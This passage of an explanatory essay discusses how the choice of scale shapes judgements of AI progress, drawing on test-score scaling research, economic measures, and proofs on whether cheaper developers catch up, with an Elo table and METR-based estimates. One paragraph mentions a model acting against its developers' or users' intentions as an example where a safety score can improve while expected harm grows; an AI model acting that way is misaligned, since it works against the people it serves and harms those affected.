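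Lewis allows that we can know more than the order of items on a scale. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similar judgements about AI models can rule out absurd scales, such as Epoch's index raised to the 250th power, but they are too rough to show that progress has doubled in speed.

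### Tying the scale to money, schooling or harm

Economists have long had the same problem with utility, the satisfaction people get from what they have. According to Bond and Lang, economists solve it by asking how much money would compensate someone for giving something up. Test scores can likewise be expressed in a unit taken from another quantity.

Bond and Lang's follow-up, *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), replaced each score with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. If children who scored 11 averaged 10.6 years and those who scored 12 averaged 10.8, the extra point counts as 0.2 years. In the working-paper version, the Black–white gap stayed at about 0.7 years in reading and close to a full year in mathematics from kindergarten through seventh grade.

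This result depends on a correction for measurement error. A noisy test predicts years of education poorly, which pulls everyone's predicted years towards the average and makes the gap between groups look too small. Without the correction, the gap seemed to grow rapidly in the early school years, particularly in reading.

An outside unit also has to suit the purpose. A scale can be based on wages or on the logarithm of wages, and Bond and Lang call the choice essentially a judgement about welfare. A rise from $20,000 to $40,000 equals a rise from $100,000 to $120,000 in dollars, but is nearly four times as large in logarithms. The dispute between Felten and Ord is similar, except that with wages we can ask what an extra $20,000 does for each person.

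Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad way to summarise AI progress. The amount people will pay for an upgraded model shows how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is. A doubling of unemployment would matter for obvious reasons, but it is hard to say why anyone should care if Epoch's index reaches 300.

He also lists problems with economic measures. They too can diverge, since AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remains hard to see. Subsidised prices can inflate demand. In winner-takes-most markets, a slightly better product can earn many times as much. Economic effects also lag behind the technology, because people need time to build products and change how they work. Some programmers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, yet the time-horizon graph has no special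 jump when they stopped.

For narrower questions, he recommends narrower measures. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk can look at the number of attacks and the price of insurance against them. None of these measures is perfect, but people already understand what their units mean.

A test score can improve while the outcome that matters gets worse. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of test tasks one year and its successor on 1% the next, but each incident does three times as much harm because the successor is more capable. The safety score rises from 98% to 99%, while the expected harm grows by half.

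### Whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones

The choice of scale also affects predictions about who will have the most capable AI. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, which spends more on compute every year, with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the fixed-budget developer's effective compute (its compute adjusted for better methods) also grows exponentially, but more slowly. In one example, it grows about 3.8-fold a year, compared with 11.4-fold for the leader.

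Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C. If both developers start with C₀, the gap after t years is

gap = P(11.4^t × C₀) − P(3.8^t × C₀)

Fogelson and colleagues assume that performance changes smoothly and never falls as compute grows. They prove that if the measure has an upper limit, the gap between the leading developer and one with a smaller budget eventually shrinks to zero, because both approach the same limit. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so on these assumptions the gap in scores must eventually shrink, and a shrinking gap is weak evidence that the underlying abilities are converging.

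If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof also requires that, from some point on, performance rises either ever more steeply or ever less steeply against log log C. Log log C grows extremely slowly. It rises as much between 10^10 and 10^20 operations as it does between 10^20 and 10^40.

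The logarithm of each developer's effective compute rises in a straight line over time, and the leader's rises about 1.8 times as fast. The difference between the two logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles near 1.8. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a constant difference of ln(1.8), or about 0.6. This is why log log C is the dividing line. A measure that grows like log log C leaves a constant gap, and only one that grows more slowly lets the gap close.

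Elo ratings that rise with log C are well above this line, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead. In this table, two programs start with the same rating as a fixed opponent. The expensive one gains 400 points a year and the cheap one gains 200, and there are no draws.

| Years | Expensive program's win rate | Cheap program's win rate | Gap in win rate | Gap in Elo | Gap in Bradley–Terry strength |
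|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 76.0% | 15 points | 200 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 90.9% | 8 points | 400 | 90 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 1 point | 800 | 9,900 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 1,200 | 999,000 |

After the first year, the cheap program is catching up in win rate but falling behind in strength, although both columns describe the same games. Win rate is the better guide for someone who only wants to beat a human champion, which a cheap smartphone can already do. Elo or strength is more useful for someone who plays the two programs against each other, because after six years the cheap one will win only one game in a thousand.

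If perfect play caps the rating, as it did for Jones's Hex programs, strength can't grow without limit and the gap in strength eventually closes.

The theorems concern the long run, and a gap can widen for years before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's tasks. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and double the leader's time horizon every seven months. Under their formulas, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks peaks at about 47 percentage points in 2028 and falls to 8 by 2033. Over the same five years, the gap in time horizons grows from about 35 hours to more than 14,000. They call these stylised estimates, not forecasts. The low-budget developer keeps up only if it has access to new methods and better chips, and leading companies may keep some methods secret.

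Governments that restrict a rival's access to advanced chips face the same measurement question. If the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the restrictions only delay the rival, and developers with small budgets will eventually reach that level too. But if the danger depends on how many targets an attacker can hit at once, extra compute may always help, and the restrictions could preserve a lasting lead.
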